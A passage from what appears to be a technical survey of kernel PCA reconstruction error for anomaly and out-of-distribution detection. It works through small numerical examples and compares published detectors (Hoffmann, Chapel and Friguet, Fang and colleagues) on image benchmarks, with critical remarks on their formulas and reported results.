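Hoffmann (2005), in *Cylindrical potential*, part of a thesis, derived that error for kernel PCA, and Hoffmann (2007), in *Kernel PCA for novelty detection*, used it as an anomaly score. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from the principal subspace is the squared length of the centred point minus its squared coordinates inside the subspace:

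$$e^2(x) = \tilde k(x, x) - \sum_{l=1}^{q} f_l(x)^2,$$

$$\tilde k(x, x) = k(x, x) - \frac{2}{N} \sum_{i} k(x, x_i) + \frac{1}{N^2} \sum_{i,j} k(x_i, x_j).$$

Everything on the right is a kernel value or a sum of kernel values. The name "reconstruction error" is slightly misleading, since computing the score doesn't involve reconstructing an input. Removing noise from an image with kernel PCA does involve finding an input whose mapped point is close to the projection. Mika and colleagues (1998) point out that an exact match may not exist and need not be unique. With a Gaussian kernel, for instance, every mapped point has length one, but the mean of two different mapped points is shorter, so no input maps to it. Hoffmann's score avoids this difficulty because it compares the mapped input with its projection in kernel space.

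### Two training points on a line

The smallest example has the training points 0 and 1, the kernel $k = e^{-d^2}$ for inputs at distance $d$, and one component. The kernel value between the two training points is $e^{-1} = 0.368$, so

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.368 \\ 0.368 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \tilde K = \begin{pmatrix} 0.316 & -0.316 \\ -0.316 & 0.316 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The only non-zero eigenvalue of $\tilde K$ is 0.632, with the eigenvector $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$. Dividing by $\sqrt{0.632}$ gives the weights 0.889 and −0.889. If $k_0$ and $k_1$ are the kernel values between a new input and the two training points, the score is

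$$e^2(x) = 1.684 - (k_0 + k_1) - \bigl( 0.889\,(k_0 - k_1) \bigr)^2.$$

At $x = 0.5$, both kernel values are 0.779 and the last term vanishes, so the score is 0.126. At $x = 3$, the kernel values are 0.0001 and 0.018, and the score is 1.665. The table also covers a much narrower kernel, a much wider one, and a version that keeps no components.

| Method | At 0 and 1 | At 0.5 | At 3 | Very far away |
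|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear PCA, one component | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $e^{-d^2}$, one component | 0 | 0.126 | 1.665 | 1.684 |
| $e^{-d^2}$, no components | 0.316 | 0.126 | 1.666 | 1.684 |
| $e^{-100 d^2}$, one component | 0 | 1.500 | 1.500 | 1.500 |
| $e^{-d^2/100}$, one component | 0 | 0.000 | 0.010 | 1.995 |

Linear PCA cannot reject any point on this line, however far away, just as it missed input B in the earlier three-feature example. Kernel PCA with a Gaussian kernel can reject distant points on the line because a principal component in kernel space does not correspond to an endless straight line in the input space.

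The scores also level off once an input is several widths away from all the training data, because its kernel values are then practically zero and the formula barely depends on $x$. An input at 4 scores 1.6838 and an input at 400 scores 1.6839. Both are easy to flag, but their scores don't show that one is much farther from the training data.

With no components, the score is the squared distance from the mean in kernel space. Hoffmann (2005) shows in *Spherical potential* that, for a Gaussian kernel, this score is a constant minus twice the average kernel value between the input and the training points. That average is proportional to a Parzen density estimate, which places a bump on every training point and averages the bumps. The score therefore ranks inputs from most to least normal exactly as the density estimate does. In the example, the bumps overlap so much that the estimate peaks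 between the training points, and 0.5 gets a lower score than the training points. Keeping the component reverses that order, so 0.5 gets a higher score than the training points.

### The width of the kernel

As the width shrinks, the kernel values between different inputs approach zero, so the mapped points become perpendicular to one another. $K$ approaches the identity matrix, and the $N - 1$ non-zero eigenvalues of $\tilde K$ all approach 1. The variance is then spread almost evenly over $N - 1$ directions, so $q$ components hold only about $q/(N-1)$ of it. Every new input gets a score near $1 + 1/N$ unless it almost coincides with a training point, as the 1.500 in the table illustrates, so the detector can't distinguish inputs that lie between training points from inputs far away from all of them.

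For a very wide kernel, the exponential is nearly a straight line in the squared distance:

$$k(x, y) \approx 1 - \frac{\lVert x - y \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

Centring removes the constant and turns the squared distances into inner products, so $\tilde K_{ij} \approx (x_i - \mu)^\top (x_j - \mu) / \sigma^2$. These are the inner products that linear PCA uses, scaled by $1/\sigma^2$. Near the training data, kernel PCA with few components therefore behaves like linear PCA, and its reconstruction error barely changes when an input moves along the kept directions. The score of 0.010 at $x = 3$ shows the start of this effect. Even a wide kernel levels off, but only at distances well beyond its width.

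Hoffmann (2005) recommends a kernel width of about 10% to 50% of the square root of the data's total variance (in the thesis's *Discussion*). That advice came mostly from data with few dimensions and may not apply to network features. The average squared distance between two training points is twice the total variance. A pair at that distance has a kernel value of $e^{-100}$ with a 10% width and $e^{-4} = 0.018$ with a 50% width. In two dimensions, every point still has much closer neighbours. In hundreds of dimensions, if the variance is spread over many of them, nearly all pairs are about equally far apart, and the detector can be in the narrow regime.

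### Hoffmann's experiments and the one-class support vector machine

Hoffmann first tested the score on synthetic shapes in the plane, where the true region of the data is known. To measure quality, Hoffmann set the threshold so that the accepted region had the same area as the true one, then counted the data points inside it. On a shape made of a ring, a line and a square, 93.7% of the points fell inside with 40 components and 68.2% with none (Hoffmann, 2005, *Spherical compared to cylindrical potential*). On a spiral-like shape, the figures were 95.0% and 25.6%. The version without components is equivalent to a Parzen estimate of the same width, so the components clearly improved on that estimate here. However, the comparison used the same width for both, and a narrower one might have suited the Parzen estimate better.

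The 2007 paper added two real datasets, handwritten digits and measurements of breast cells for cancer diagnosis. The main rival was the one-class support vector machine (one-class SVM), which looks for a plane in kernel space that separates most of the training data from the origin with the widest possible margin. Its anomaly score is

$$S(x) = \rho - \sum_i \beta_i\, k(x_i, x), \qquad 0 \le \beta_i \le \frac{1}{\nu N}, \quad \sum_i \beta_i = 1,$$

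where $\rho$ is the offset of the plane and $\nu$ limits the share of training points on the wrong side. With a small $\nu$, most of the weights $\beta_i$ are usually zero, which makes the detector fast. With $\nu = 1$, all weights must equal $1/N$, and the score orders inputs as a Parzen estimate does.

With a Gaussian kernel, the data lie on a sphere, and the plane cuts a round cap from it. The cap extends equally far in every direction, even if the data spread widely in some directions and hardly at all in others. A boundary based on reconstruction error can follow that uneven spread. Roth (2004), in *Outlier Detection with One-class Kernel Fisher Discriminants*, raises another objection to most one-class methods, that the user must state the expected share of outliers in advance. If the training data are clean, a method that must exclude 5% of them will exclude good data.

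In the abstract, Hoffmann calls the results of kernel PCA "competitive", which seems about right. Boley's lecture slides in *Fisher Discriminant Analysis with Kernels* reproduce the plots. For the digits, the detector modelled images of the digit 0, reduced to 8 by 8 pixels, with up to 200 components, whereas linear PCA can have at most 64 on images of that size. Hoffmann compared kernel PCA with linear PCA, a Parzen estimate and one-class SVMs of several widths. The plot of AUROC against kernel width spans 95.5% to 100% for the digits, but only 99.58% to 99.72% for the breast cells. Any visible gap between kernel PCA and the Parzen estimate on the breast cells is therefore at most 0.14 percentage points, so that dataset is too easy to show whether the components help.

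Hoffmann's thesis also points out that a Gaussian kernel builds the score from round bumps in the input space, so it may take many bumps to cover a long thin cloud that one ellipsoid would describe. A mixture of local linear PCA models did better than kernel PCA at predicting the positions of a robot arm. Unlike the Mahalanobis distance, a Gaussian kernel on raw features does not adapt to long thin clouds automatically.

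### A statistical test on the error

A reconstruction error has no natural scale, so someone has to choose a threshold. Errors on the training points are a poor guide because the subspace was fitted to those points. In the two-point example, these errors are exactly 0, and a threshold just above 0 would reject every new input that isn't nearly identical to a training point.

Chapel and Friguet (2014), in *Anomaly detection with score functions based on the reconstruction error of the kernel PCA*, solve this by leaving each training point out in turn. They compute its error $\tau_{-i}(x_i)$ from the other $N - 1$ points and compare the error $\tau(x)$ of a new input with these values:

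$$\hat p(x) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[ \tau(x) \le \tau_{-i}(x_i) \right].$$

$\hat p(x)$ is the share of training points that fit the rest of the data no better than the new input. The test flags the input if $\hat p(x) \le \alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the acceptable rate of false alarms. With 50 training points, $\hat p$ moves in steps of 2%, so an $\alpha$ below 2% needs more data.

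Their error differs from Hoffmann's in two ways. It omits the centring, and it keeps every component, which removes the choice of $q$. The score is then the squared distance from the mapped input to the span of all the mapped training points:

$$\tau(x) = k(x, x) - \mathbf{k}(x)^\top K^{-1} \mathbf{k}(x),$$

where $\mathbf{k}(x)$ lists the kernel values between $x$ and the training points. Leaving points out does not require $N$ separate matrix inversions, because $\tau_{-i}(x_i)$ equals 1 divided by the $i$-th diagonal entry of $K^{-1}$. In the two-point example, both left-out errors are 0.865. An input at 3 has an error of 0.9996 and gets $\hat p = 0$, while an input at 0.5 has an error of 0.113 and gets $\hat p = 1$.

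Chapel and Friguet show that a test based on kernel PCA's reconstruction error detects at least as many anomalies as any other test with the same false-alarm rate, provided the anomalies are spread evenly over the region where normal data occur. OOD images rarely meet this condition because they tend to cluster and mostly fall outside that region.

A later summary by Friguet and Chapel (2016), *Un test statistique pour la détection d'anomalies basé sur l'erreur de reconstruction*, compares the test with a one-class SVM and with k-LPE, a nearest-neighbour test. They took one class of each dataset as normal and averaged the results over 100 random training samples. The table gives AUROC in percent for training samples of 100 points. The first three datasets have fewer than ten features, and the others have at least 60.

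| Dataset | Kernel PCA test | k-LPE | One-class SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 90.47 | 89.77 | 86.82 |
| Diabetes | 74.11 | 74.75 | 67.36 |
| Thyroid | 99.04 | 98.52 | 97.10 |
| Mushroom | 99.04 | 98.68 | 84.48 |
| Sonar | 73.12 | 70.34 | 61.79 |
| USPS digits | 97.95 | 97.05 | 93.49 |

The one-class SVM came last on all six datasets, but the kernel test's lead over nearest neighbours was below one point on all except Sonar. The difference was larger near the threshold. With $\alpha = 5\%$ and 100 training digits, the kernel test missed 11.9% of the anomalous digits and k-LPE missed 19.0%.

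The false-alarm rate of the kernel test was also more reliable. At $\alpha = 5\%$, it stayed between 4.2% and 6.1% on every dataset and sample size. With 500 mushrooms and $\alpha = 2\%$, k-LPE wrongly flagged 40% of the normal ones, compared with 1.8% for the kernel test. However, a test with an accurate false-alarm rate can still miss most anomalies. On Sonar with 100 training points and $\alpha = 5\%$, the kernel test missed 89% of them.

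### Kernel null space

Hoffmann's score does not use class labels. The kernel null-space method, which Bodesheim and colleagues published in 2013, uses them to find directions in kernel space along which the training points within each class do not vary but the classes remain apart. Linear discriminant analysis maximises the ratio of between-class to within-class variation, and along these directions that ratio is infinite because the within-class variation is zero.

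The method first uses kernel PCA to find a set of axes for the space that the training points span. It then finds the null directions within that space, normally $C - 1$ of them for $C$ classes. All the training points of a class project to a single target point, and the anomaly score of a new input is the distance from its projection to the nearest target. Mapping each class to a single point resembles neural collapse, but here a projection computed after training does this exactly, whatever the network has learned.

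With only one class, the method separates the data from the origin, as the one-class SVM does, but requires all training points to lie at exactly the same distance along one direction. Up to a constant factor, the score is

$$S(x) = \left| 1 - \sum_i \beta_i\, k(x_i, x) \right|, \qquad K\beta = \mathbf{1}.$$

For the two training points 0 and 1, both weights are 0.731. The score is 0 at the training points, 0.14 at 0.5 and 0.99 at 3, and it levels off at 1.

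Bodesheim and colleagues tested the method on photographs from Caltech-256 and ImageNet with several known classes, and it outperformed all the detectors they compared it with. It has no $q$ or $\nu$ to tune. It needs a space with enough dimensions for such directions to exist. A Gaussian kernel guarantees this, but 2,048 raw features with a million training images do not. The method also makes no allowance for noise, because it requires zero variation within each class. If two nearly identical training images have different labels, it must still send them to different targets, so a small change to an input near them can move its projection a long way.

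### The cost of exact kernel PCA

All these methods start from the $N \times N$ kernel matrix. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, it has 2.5 billion entries and takes up 20 gigabytes at eight bytes per entry. For the 1.28 million images of ImageNet-1K, it would take up about 13 terabytes. A full eigendecomposition takes time proportional to $N^3$, as does the matrix inversion in Chapel and Friguet's test, so ImageNet-1K would take roughly 17,000 times as long as CIFAR-10. Iterative algorithms that compute only the leading components take much less time, but they still have to store the matrix or keep recomputing its entries.

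Scoring also takes a lot of computation. Each new input requires $N$ kernel evaluations, which all the components can share. With 2,048 features and 1.28 million training images, that is about 2.6 billion multiplications per input. The detector must also store every training feature vector, as the nearest-neighbour detector does.

Schölkopf and colleagues ran into this limit with 7,291 training digits and built the kernel matrix from only 3,000 of them. They also suggested speeding up scoring by approximating each component's sum over all training points with a sum over a few well-chosen points. Kernel PCA on ImageNet features needs approximations that take even less computation, or a kernel whose mapping is simple enough to compute directly, such as the scaling to unit length in CoP.

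## Choosing and approximating the kernel for network features

Exact kernel PCA is impractical on ImageNet-1K, and the method does not specify which kernel suits a network's features. To address both problems, Fang and colleagues (NeurIPS 2024) proposed a kernel for the feature vector $z$ of a trained classifier and approximated it with random numbers. Their extended version, accepted by *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence* in 2026, adds a second approximation built from training examples.

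### The nearest-neighbour detector as a kernel

Fang and colleagues found their kernel by taking apart the nearest-neighbour detector of Sun and colleagues, which measures distances between feature vectors of unit length. The scaling alone gives CoP and its cosine kernel. To use the distances as well, they apply a Gaussian kernel to the scaled vectors:

$$k(z, z') = \exp\left( -\gamma \left\lVert \frac{z}{\lVert z \rVert} - \frac{z'}{\lVert z' \rVert} \right\rVert^2 \right).$$

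Here $\gamma = 1/(2\sigma^2)$, so a large $\gamma$ means a narrow kernel. Fang and colleagues call this the cosine-Gaussian kernel. Two unit vectors at an angle $\theta$ have a squared distance of $2 - 2\cos\theta$, so the kernel depends only on the angle:

$$k(z, z') = e^{-2\gamma (1 - \cos\theta)}.$$

The nearest training vector always has the largest kernel value.

Compared with the cosine kernel, the Gaussian kernel makes the detector rely more on close neighbours, as nearest-neighbour search does. At angles of 20, 60 and 90 degrees, the cosine kernel has the values 0.94, 0.50 and 0, while the cosine-Gaussian kernel with $\gamma = 2$ has the values 0.79, 0.14 and 0.02. A training vector 60 degrees away therefore loses most of its influence. The papers justify the Gaussian kernel by saying that it preserves distances, which nearest-neighbour search had shown to be informative. This can't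 be the whole reason, because the cosine kernel preserves them too, since $\cos\theta$ determines the distance between two unit vectors.

### Random Fourier features

A Gaussian kernel maps its inputs to infinitely many dimensions, but a list of $M$ random cosines can approximate the mapping. For each entry, the method draws a random vector $\omega_i$ from a Gaussian distribution with variance $2\gamma$ in every direction and a random offset $u_i$ between 0 and $2\pi$. It then maps a scaled feature vector $\bar z = z / \lVert z \rVert$ to

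$$\phi(\bar z) = \sqrt{\frac{2}{M}} \left[ \cos(\omega_1^\top \bar z + u_1), \;\dots,\; \cos(\omega_M^\top \bar z + u_M) \right].$$

These are random Fourier features. To see why they work, take the inner product of two mapped vectors. It is an average of $M$ terms of the form

$$2\cos(\omega^\top \bar z + u)\cos(\omega^\top \bar z' + u) = \cos\bigl(\omega^\top(\bar z - \bar z')\bigr) + \cos\bigl(\omega^\top(\bar z + \bar z') + 2u\bigr).$$

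The last cosine averages to zero over the random offset. The other averages to the kernel value, $e^{-\gamma \lVert \bar z - \bar z' \rVert^2}$, over the Gaussian $\omega$. With $M = 4096$, which Fang and colleagues use for a ResNet-50, the typical error of a single kernel value is between 0.011 and 0.016.

The rest is ordinary PCA:

1. Scale all training feature vectors to unit length and map them with $\phi$.
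2. Compute the mean $\mu_\phi$ and the covariance matrix of the mapped vectors, and keep the top $q$ eigenvectors as the columns of $U_q$.
3. Map a new input in the same way and take the length of its residual, $\left\lVert (I - U_q U_q^\top)(\phi(\bar z) - \mu_\phi) \right\rVert$.

The $4096 \times 4096$ covariance matrix takes up 134 megabytes, compared with about 13 terabytes for the full kernel matrix of ImageNet-1K. The first paper calls this detector CoRP.

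### Nyström landmarks

Random Fourier features are the same whatever the training data look like. The Nyström method instead selects $M$ training examples $\tilde z_1, \dots, \tilde z_M$, called landmarks, and describes every input by its kernel values to them. If $\tilde K = \tilde U \tilde\Lambda \tilde U^\top$ is the eigendecomposition of the landmarks' own kernel matrix, the mapping is

$$\phi(z) = \tilde\Lambda^{-1/2}\, \tilde U^\top \left[ k(z, \tilde z_1), \;\dots,\; k(z, \tilde z_M) \right]^\top.$$

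The matrix in front makes the inner product of two mapped landmarks exactly equal to their kernel value. For other inputs, the mapping keeps only the part of the true mapped point that lies in the span of the mapped landmarks. PCA and the reconstruction error are then computed as before.

Landmarks are usually drawn at random, but Fang and colleagues use the 2,048 training images on which the classifier is least confident, meaning those with the highest energy scores. They call these "low-energy" landmarks because they define energy with the opposite sign. They compare these landmarks to the support vectors of a support vector machine, which are the training points near the decision boundary that alone determine its position.

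### Results with a ResNet-50

The table shows FPR95 and AUROC in percent, with ImageNet-1K as the ID dataset.

| OOD set | Energy | Nearest neighbours | Random features | Nyström |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 55.72 / 89.95 | 59.00 / 86.47 | 50.07 / 89.32 | 38.61 / 91.18 |
| SUN | 59.26 / 85.89 | 68.82 / 80.72 | 62.56 / 83.74 | 43.47 / 90.20 |
| Places | 64.92 / 82.86 | 76.28 / 75.76 | 72.76 / 78.91 | 57.35 / 85.30 |
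| Textures | 53.72 / 85.99 | 11.77 / 97.07 | 9.02 / 98.14 | 13.16 / 97.41 |
| Average | 58.41 / 86.17 | 53.97 / 85.01 | 48.60 / 87.53 | 38.15 / 91.02 |

Both kernel versions have better averages than nearest neighbours. However, the random-feature version's lead over the energy score comes from Textures, as did CoP's lead over the softmax score. On the other three sets, the random-feature version accepts 61.8% of OOD images on average, compared with 60.0% for the energy score. The Nyström version accepts 46.5% on those three sets, so its improvement is much broader.

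On the ResNet-50 with supervised contrastive training, the average FPR95 was 32.11% with random features, 20.09% with Nyström landmarks and 38.47% with nearest neighbours. On Textures, however, the landmarks did worse than random features, with an FPR95 of 24.49% compared with 10.23%. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, the two approximations were much closer. Random features gave 27.34% and landmarks 25.73% with standard training, and 7.35% and 7.64% with contrastive training. Both beat nearest neighbours with either kind of training.

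Fang and colleagues also tried other kernels on the standard ResNet-50, with and without scaling to unit length. The Laplacian kernel resembles the Gaussian but uses the sum of absolute differences instead of the squared distance. The linear kernel needs no approximation.

| Kernel | Raw features, random mapping | Scaled features, random mapping | Scaled features, Nyström |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 84.41 / 57.46 | 58.40 / 83.86 | – |
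| Polynomial | 96.91 / 47.22 | 68.01 / 77.95 | 58.42 / 83.79 |
| Laplacian | 94.82 / 50.17 | 62.54 / 80.60 | 54.05 / 86.71 |
| Gaussian | 94.88 / 50.60 | 48.60 / 87.53 | 38.15 / 91.02 |

Without scaling, the Gaussian kernel does no better than guessing, which would accept about 95% of OOD images. Fang and colleagues attribute this to differences in length between ID and OOD features. The kernel's width may also be a cause. Guan and colleagues' figures for a ResNet-50 imply an average squared distance of almost 800 between two ImageNet feature vectors. With $\gamma = 1$, the kernel value at that distance is practically zero, so the detector would treat nearly every new input alike. The same $\gamma$ would be reasonable for scaled vectors, whose squared distance is at most 4. A width suited to scaled features therefore doesn't work for raw ones, but a much wider kernel might do better.

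The extended paper also reports an average FPR95 of 38.15% and an average AUROC of 35.44% for the Gaussian kernel on raw features with Nyström landmarks. These numbers cannot both be right. If the detector accepts 38.15% of OOD images, the other 61.85% score higher than 95% of the ID images, so the AUROC must be at least 58.8%. The table above therefore omits this result.

### What the landmarks contribute

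Fang and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the landmarks. The table gives FPR95 in percent, with CoP and random features for comparison.

| Detector | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least confident landmarks | 38.61 | 43.47 | 57.35 | 13.16 | 38.15 |
| Landmarks drawn at random | 52.28 | 61.50 | 73.59 | 12.38 | 49.94 |
| Most confident landmarks | 67.04 | 75.47 | 82.43 | 7.98 | 58.23 |
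| Random Fourier features | 50.07 | 62.56 | 72.76 | 9.02 | 48.60 |
| CoP | 67.25 | 75.53 | 82.48 | 8.33 | 58.40 |

Randomly drawn landmarks and random Fourier features approximate the same kernel in unrelated ways, yet their averages differ by only 1.3 points, so exact kernel PCA with this kernel would probably also average near 50%. The 12-point gap between random and least confident landmarks therefore seems to come from departing from the exact kernel in a way that helps detection, although the extended paper attributes the Nyström method's lead to its "superior approximation ability". With the most confident landmarks, the results are almost identical to CoP's on every set, so the Gaussian kernel seems to add nothing in that case.

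Fang and colleagues attribute the gain to the landmarks' position near the boundary between ID and OOD inputs, which should make the errors more sensitive to a shift. The formula suggests this might happen because the mapping drops whatever lies outside the span of the mapped landmarks, and so represents training images classified with low confidence more precisely than those classified with high confidence. If OOD images resemble the low-confidence ones, their mapped points will vary more and their residuals will be longer. Neither paper tests this explanation directly.

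Choosing landmarks by energy also means that the detector no longer relies on features alone, because the classifier's logits determine which training images it compares new inputs with. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the logits, as in ViM, which adds them explicitly.

### Width, rank and number of features

Both versions have three settings: the width $\gamma$, the number $q$ of components to keep, and the number $M$ of random features or landmarks. Fang and colleagues varied one setting at a time on ImageNet-1K.

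Detection was best at intermediate widths, as expected from the limiting cases in the previous section. The Nyström version was considerably more sensitive to $\gamma$ than random features.

The best share of variance to keep also depends on the approximation. The Nyström version needed more than 99%, while random features worked well with a moderate share. Fang and colleagues suggest random features may concentrate the useful information in fewer components. A rule such as "keep 90% of the variance", which worked for CoP, therefore doesn't transfer from one version to the other.

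Raising $M$ helped both versions. With the least confident training images as landmarks, 1,024 of them already beat 4,096 random features.

All these curves show averages over the four OOD test sets, so choosing the best width from them means tuning on the test data. This can make a detector look better than it is, especially if its performance depends heavily on $\gamma$. Fang and colleagues name the hand-picked kernel and its carefully tuned parameters as a limitation of their method.

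The extended version instead tries to learn the kernel from ID data. One approach fits a Gaussian process, a probabilistic model built on a kernel, to the training labels and uses the kernel parameters that best explain them. Another keeps only the random features that give high kernel values to pairs of images from the same class and low values to pairs from different classes. For comparison, Fang and colleagues trained a small autoencoder, a network that compresses the feature vector and reconstructs it, and used its reconstruction error as the score.

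| Detector | Mapped dimensions | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random features, width set by hand | 4,096 | 48.60 | 87.53 |
| Random features, selected using labels | 1,961 | 46.59 | 87.85 |
| Random features, Gaussian process | 2,048 | 42.36 | 89.84 |
| Nyström, width set by hand | 2,048 | 38.15 | 91.02 |
| Nyström, Gaussian process | 2,048 | 32.34 | 92.51 |
| Autoencoder | 2,048 | 60.18 | 82.79 |

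The Gaussian process improved both approximations by about six points, and its objective uses no OOD images. This addresses much of the concern about the width, although $q$ and $M$ still have to be chosen. The autoencoder did slightly worse than CoP, so non-linearity alone isn't enough to make a mapping help. Fang and colleagues point out that the autoencoder is trained to reconstruct ID features accurately, but not to reconstruct OOD features badly.

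### Results with a vision transformer

The advantage over simpler scores largely disappears on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K and fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K. NNGuide is a nearest-neighbour score that also uses the energy score. The last column of the table gives the average AUROC, and the other figures are FPR95 in percent.

| Detector | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average FPR95 | Average AUROC |
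|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max. softmax | 27.58 | 57.43 | 61.13 | 53.21 | 49.84 | 87.11 |
| Energy | 12.64 | 48.05 | 56.41 | 46.79 | 40.97 | 87.94 |
| Mahalanobis | 4.94 | 58.77 | 65.62 | 43.49 | 43.21 | 90.69 |
| ViM | 3.42 | 49.66 | 59.69 | 42.55 | 38.83 | 89.85 |
| Nearest neighbours | 29.46 | 72.15 | 74.17 | 51.21 | 56.75 | 86.65 |
| NNGuide | 9.17 | 45.64 | 53.82 | 39.26 | 36.97 | 91.31 |
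| Random features | 10.30 | 68.73 | 76.59 | 49.40 | 51.25 | 87.34 |
| Nyström | 4.20 | 49.30 | 61.00 | 53.17 | 41.92 | 88.92 |
| Both kernel versions | 1.06 | 30.07 | 41.30 | 56.38 | 32.20 | 88.59 |

Both kernel versions beat nearest neighbours, but on their own they have a higher FPR95 than the energy score. The random-feature version also has a slightly higher FPR95 than the maximum softmax probability. The Nyström version performs close to the Mahalanobis distance, with a slightly lower FPR95 and a lower AUROC.

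Fang and colleagues describe the combination of their two versions as the new state of the art. It has the lowest average FPR95 by almost five points, but its average AUROC is below those of NNGuide, the Mahalanobis distance, ViM and the Nyström version alone. On Textures, it has the highest FPR95 and the lowest AUROC (78.1%) of these detectors. Textures was the easiest set for nearest neighbours and both kernel versions with the standard ResNet-50, but with this network all three have a much lower FPR95 on iNaturalist than on Textures.

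### Multiplying the kernel error into other scores

Guan and colleagues multiplied other scores by their length-normalised PCA error, and Fang and colleagues used the kernel PCA error instead. BATS, one of the methods combined with these errors, clips both unusually large and unusually small feature values, whereas ReAct clips only large ones. The table gives average FPR95 on the standard ResNet-50, in percent.

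| Partner score | Alone | With PCA error | With CoP | With random features | With Nyström |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max. softmax | 66.95 | 62.71 | 62.28 | 54.46 | – |
| Energy | 58.41 | 49.50 | 47.02 | 32.65 | – |
| BATS | 44.01 | 33.23 | 30.29 | 24.41 | – |
| ReAct | 31.43 | 18.66 | 19.73 | 17.68 | 15.26 |

Combining the energy score with the kernel error lowers FPR95 by 17 points more than combining it with the linear PCA error. With ReAct, the kernel error's gain over linear PCA is only one point with random features and 3.4 points with Nyström landmarks, and CoP does slightly worse than Guan and colleagues' error. ReAct's clipping and the kernel probably correct some of the same mistakes.

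Nyström landmarks made a bigger difference on MobileNetV2, a smaller network. ReAct's average FPR95 was 48.91% alone, 36.75% with the PCA error, 34.66% with random features and 26.42% with Nyström landmarks.

### Time and memory

The two papers report different running times for the same random-feature detector. All times are for one image with a ResNet-50 and exclude the network's computation of the features.

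| Detector | Time | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 15.59 ms | 20 GiB |
| CoP (first paper) | 0.035 ms | 22 MiB |
| Random features (first paper) | 0.086 ms | 29 MiB |
| Random features (extended version) | 0.464 ms | 93 MiB |
| Nyström (extended version) | 0.212 ms | 83 MiB |

The first paper counts only the storage for the matrix $U_q$ and the mean. The detector also has to store 4,096 random vectors $\omega_i$ of 2,048 numbers each. At eight bytes per number, they take up 64 MiB, which is the difference between 29 and 93 MiB. The time reported in the extended version may be longer because the first paper left out the mapping, but the papers don't explain it. By the less favourable figures, the random-feature detector is still about 34 times as fast as nearest-neighbour search and needs about 1/220 of the storage.

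The first paper also describes CoP's time and memory as constant, $O(1)$, on the grounds that scaling a vector takes almost no computation. This leaves out the projection onto the principal subspace, which takes $mq$ multiplications for $m$ features and $q$ directions and requires storing just as many numbers. CoP's 22 MiB correspond to about 1,400 directions with 2,048 entries each, so a single projection takes almost three million multiplications. With random features, the mapping alone takes $mM$ multiplications, about 8.4 million, and the projection takes another $Mq$. The papers' $O(M)$ treats $m$ and $q$ as constants. None of these time and memory requirements depends on the number of training images, which is the detectors' real advantage over nearest neighbours.

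### The papers' formula for exact kernel PCA

Both papers also compare their approximations with what they call exact kernel PCA. They compute its error as

$$e^k(x) = \left\lVert A^\top \mathbf{k}(x) \right\rVert,$$

where $\mathbf{k}(x)$ lists the kernel values between the new input and all training points, and the columns of $A$ are the eigenvectors of the kernel matrix $K$ with the smallest eigenvalues. This is not the reconstruction error of kernel PCA. It contains nothing but kernel values to training points, so with a Gaussian kernel it falls towards 0 for inputs far from all of them. Hoffmann's error is largest there.

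The mistake comes from one step in the proof. In the appendix of the extended version, Fang and colleagues first show that the error equals the length of the projection onto the discarded directions. That is correct for a mapping with finitely many dimensions. They then replace the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix with those of $K$, citing the usual kernel trick. But an eigenvector $u_j$ of $K$ only holds weights, which still need dividing by the square root of the eigenvalue $\kappa_j$. With a Gaussian kernel, a new input also has a part outside the span of the training points, which no eigenvector of $K$ can capture. Even without centring, which the formula omits as well, the squared error should be

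$$\underbrace{k(x, x) - \mathbf{k}(x)^\top K^{-1} \mathbf{k}(x)}_{\text{outside the span}} \;+\; \sum_{j \text{ discarded}} \frac{\bigl(u_j^\top \mathbf{k}(x)\bigr)^2}{\kappa_j}.$$

Chapel and Friguet use the first term as the score for their test. Fang and colleagues omit this term and the division by $\kappa_j$ from their formula.

The table shows how much this matters for the two training points from the previous section, 0 and 1, with the kernel $e^{-d^2}$. Each method keeps one component, and the Nyström version uses both points as landmarks.

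| Squared error | At 0 and 1 | At 0.5 | At 3 | Very far away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann | 0 | 0.126 | 1.665 | 1.684 |
| Nyström detector | 0 | 0.013 | 0.666 | 0.684 |
| "Exact" formula | 0.200 | 0 | 0.0002 | 0 |

The formula gives the training points the highest score and distant inputs the lowest. Leaving out the centring does not explain this, because the correct error without centring would still be lower at the training points (0.316) than at 3 (1.000). The Nyström detector also loses the part outside the span, but it subtracts the mean of the mapped training points. A distant input maps close to the origin, far from that mean, so its error stays large.

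The effect is milder for the cosine-Gaussian kernel, because two unit vectors are never more than 2 apart and so the kernel values cannot reach 0. With the cosine kernel alone, the main problem is the missing division. Without it, each squared coordinate along a discarded direction is multiplied by that direction's eigenvalue, so the directions in which the training data vary least contribute almost nothing.

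The first paper tested the formula with 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images and found that it detected OOD images less well than CoP and CoRP. Fang and colleagues concluded that explicit mappings are more effective than kernel functions, as well as faster. They cannot be more effective in the case of CoP, because the cosine kernel's mapping is exact, so PCA on the scaled features and correctly computed kernel PCA must give identical errors on the same training data. The faulty formula probably caused the gap.

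The extended version reports only a marginal gap between the approximate errors and the "exact" ones, and takes this as evidence that the approximations are accurate. The small gap does not show this, because the "exact" errors are a different score. The detection results in the tables are unaffected, because both detectors compute their errors from explicitly mapped, centred features, without the formula.

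## Spectra of gradients, activation maps and hidden states

Kernel PCA on network features needs a kernel, which Fang and colleagues chose by hand or fitted to the training labels. A kernel can also be built from a trained network's gradients. The gradient of an output $f(x)$ with respect to the network's parameters $w$ has one entry per parameter, often many millions, and each entry is the rate at which the output changes as that parameter increases.

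*On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (Huang, Geng and Li, 2021) introduced GradNorm, a detector that uses only the gradient's length. GradNorm computes the gradient of the divergence between the softmax output and a uniform distribution, and this gradient tends to be longer for ID inputs. Spectral detectors also use the gradient's direction.

### GradPCA and the neural tangent kernel

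The neural tangent kernel is the inner product of two gradients:

$$k(x, x') = \nabla_w f(x)^\top \, \nabla_w f(x').$$

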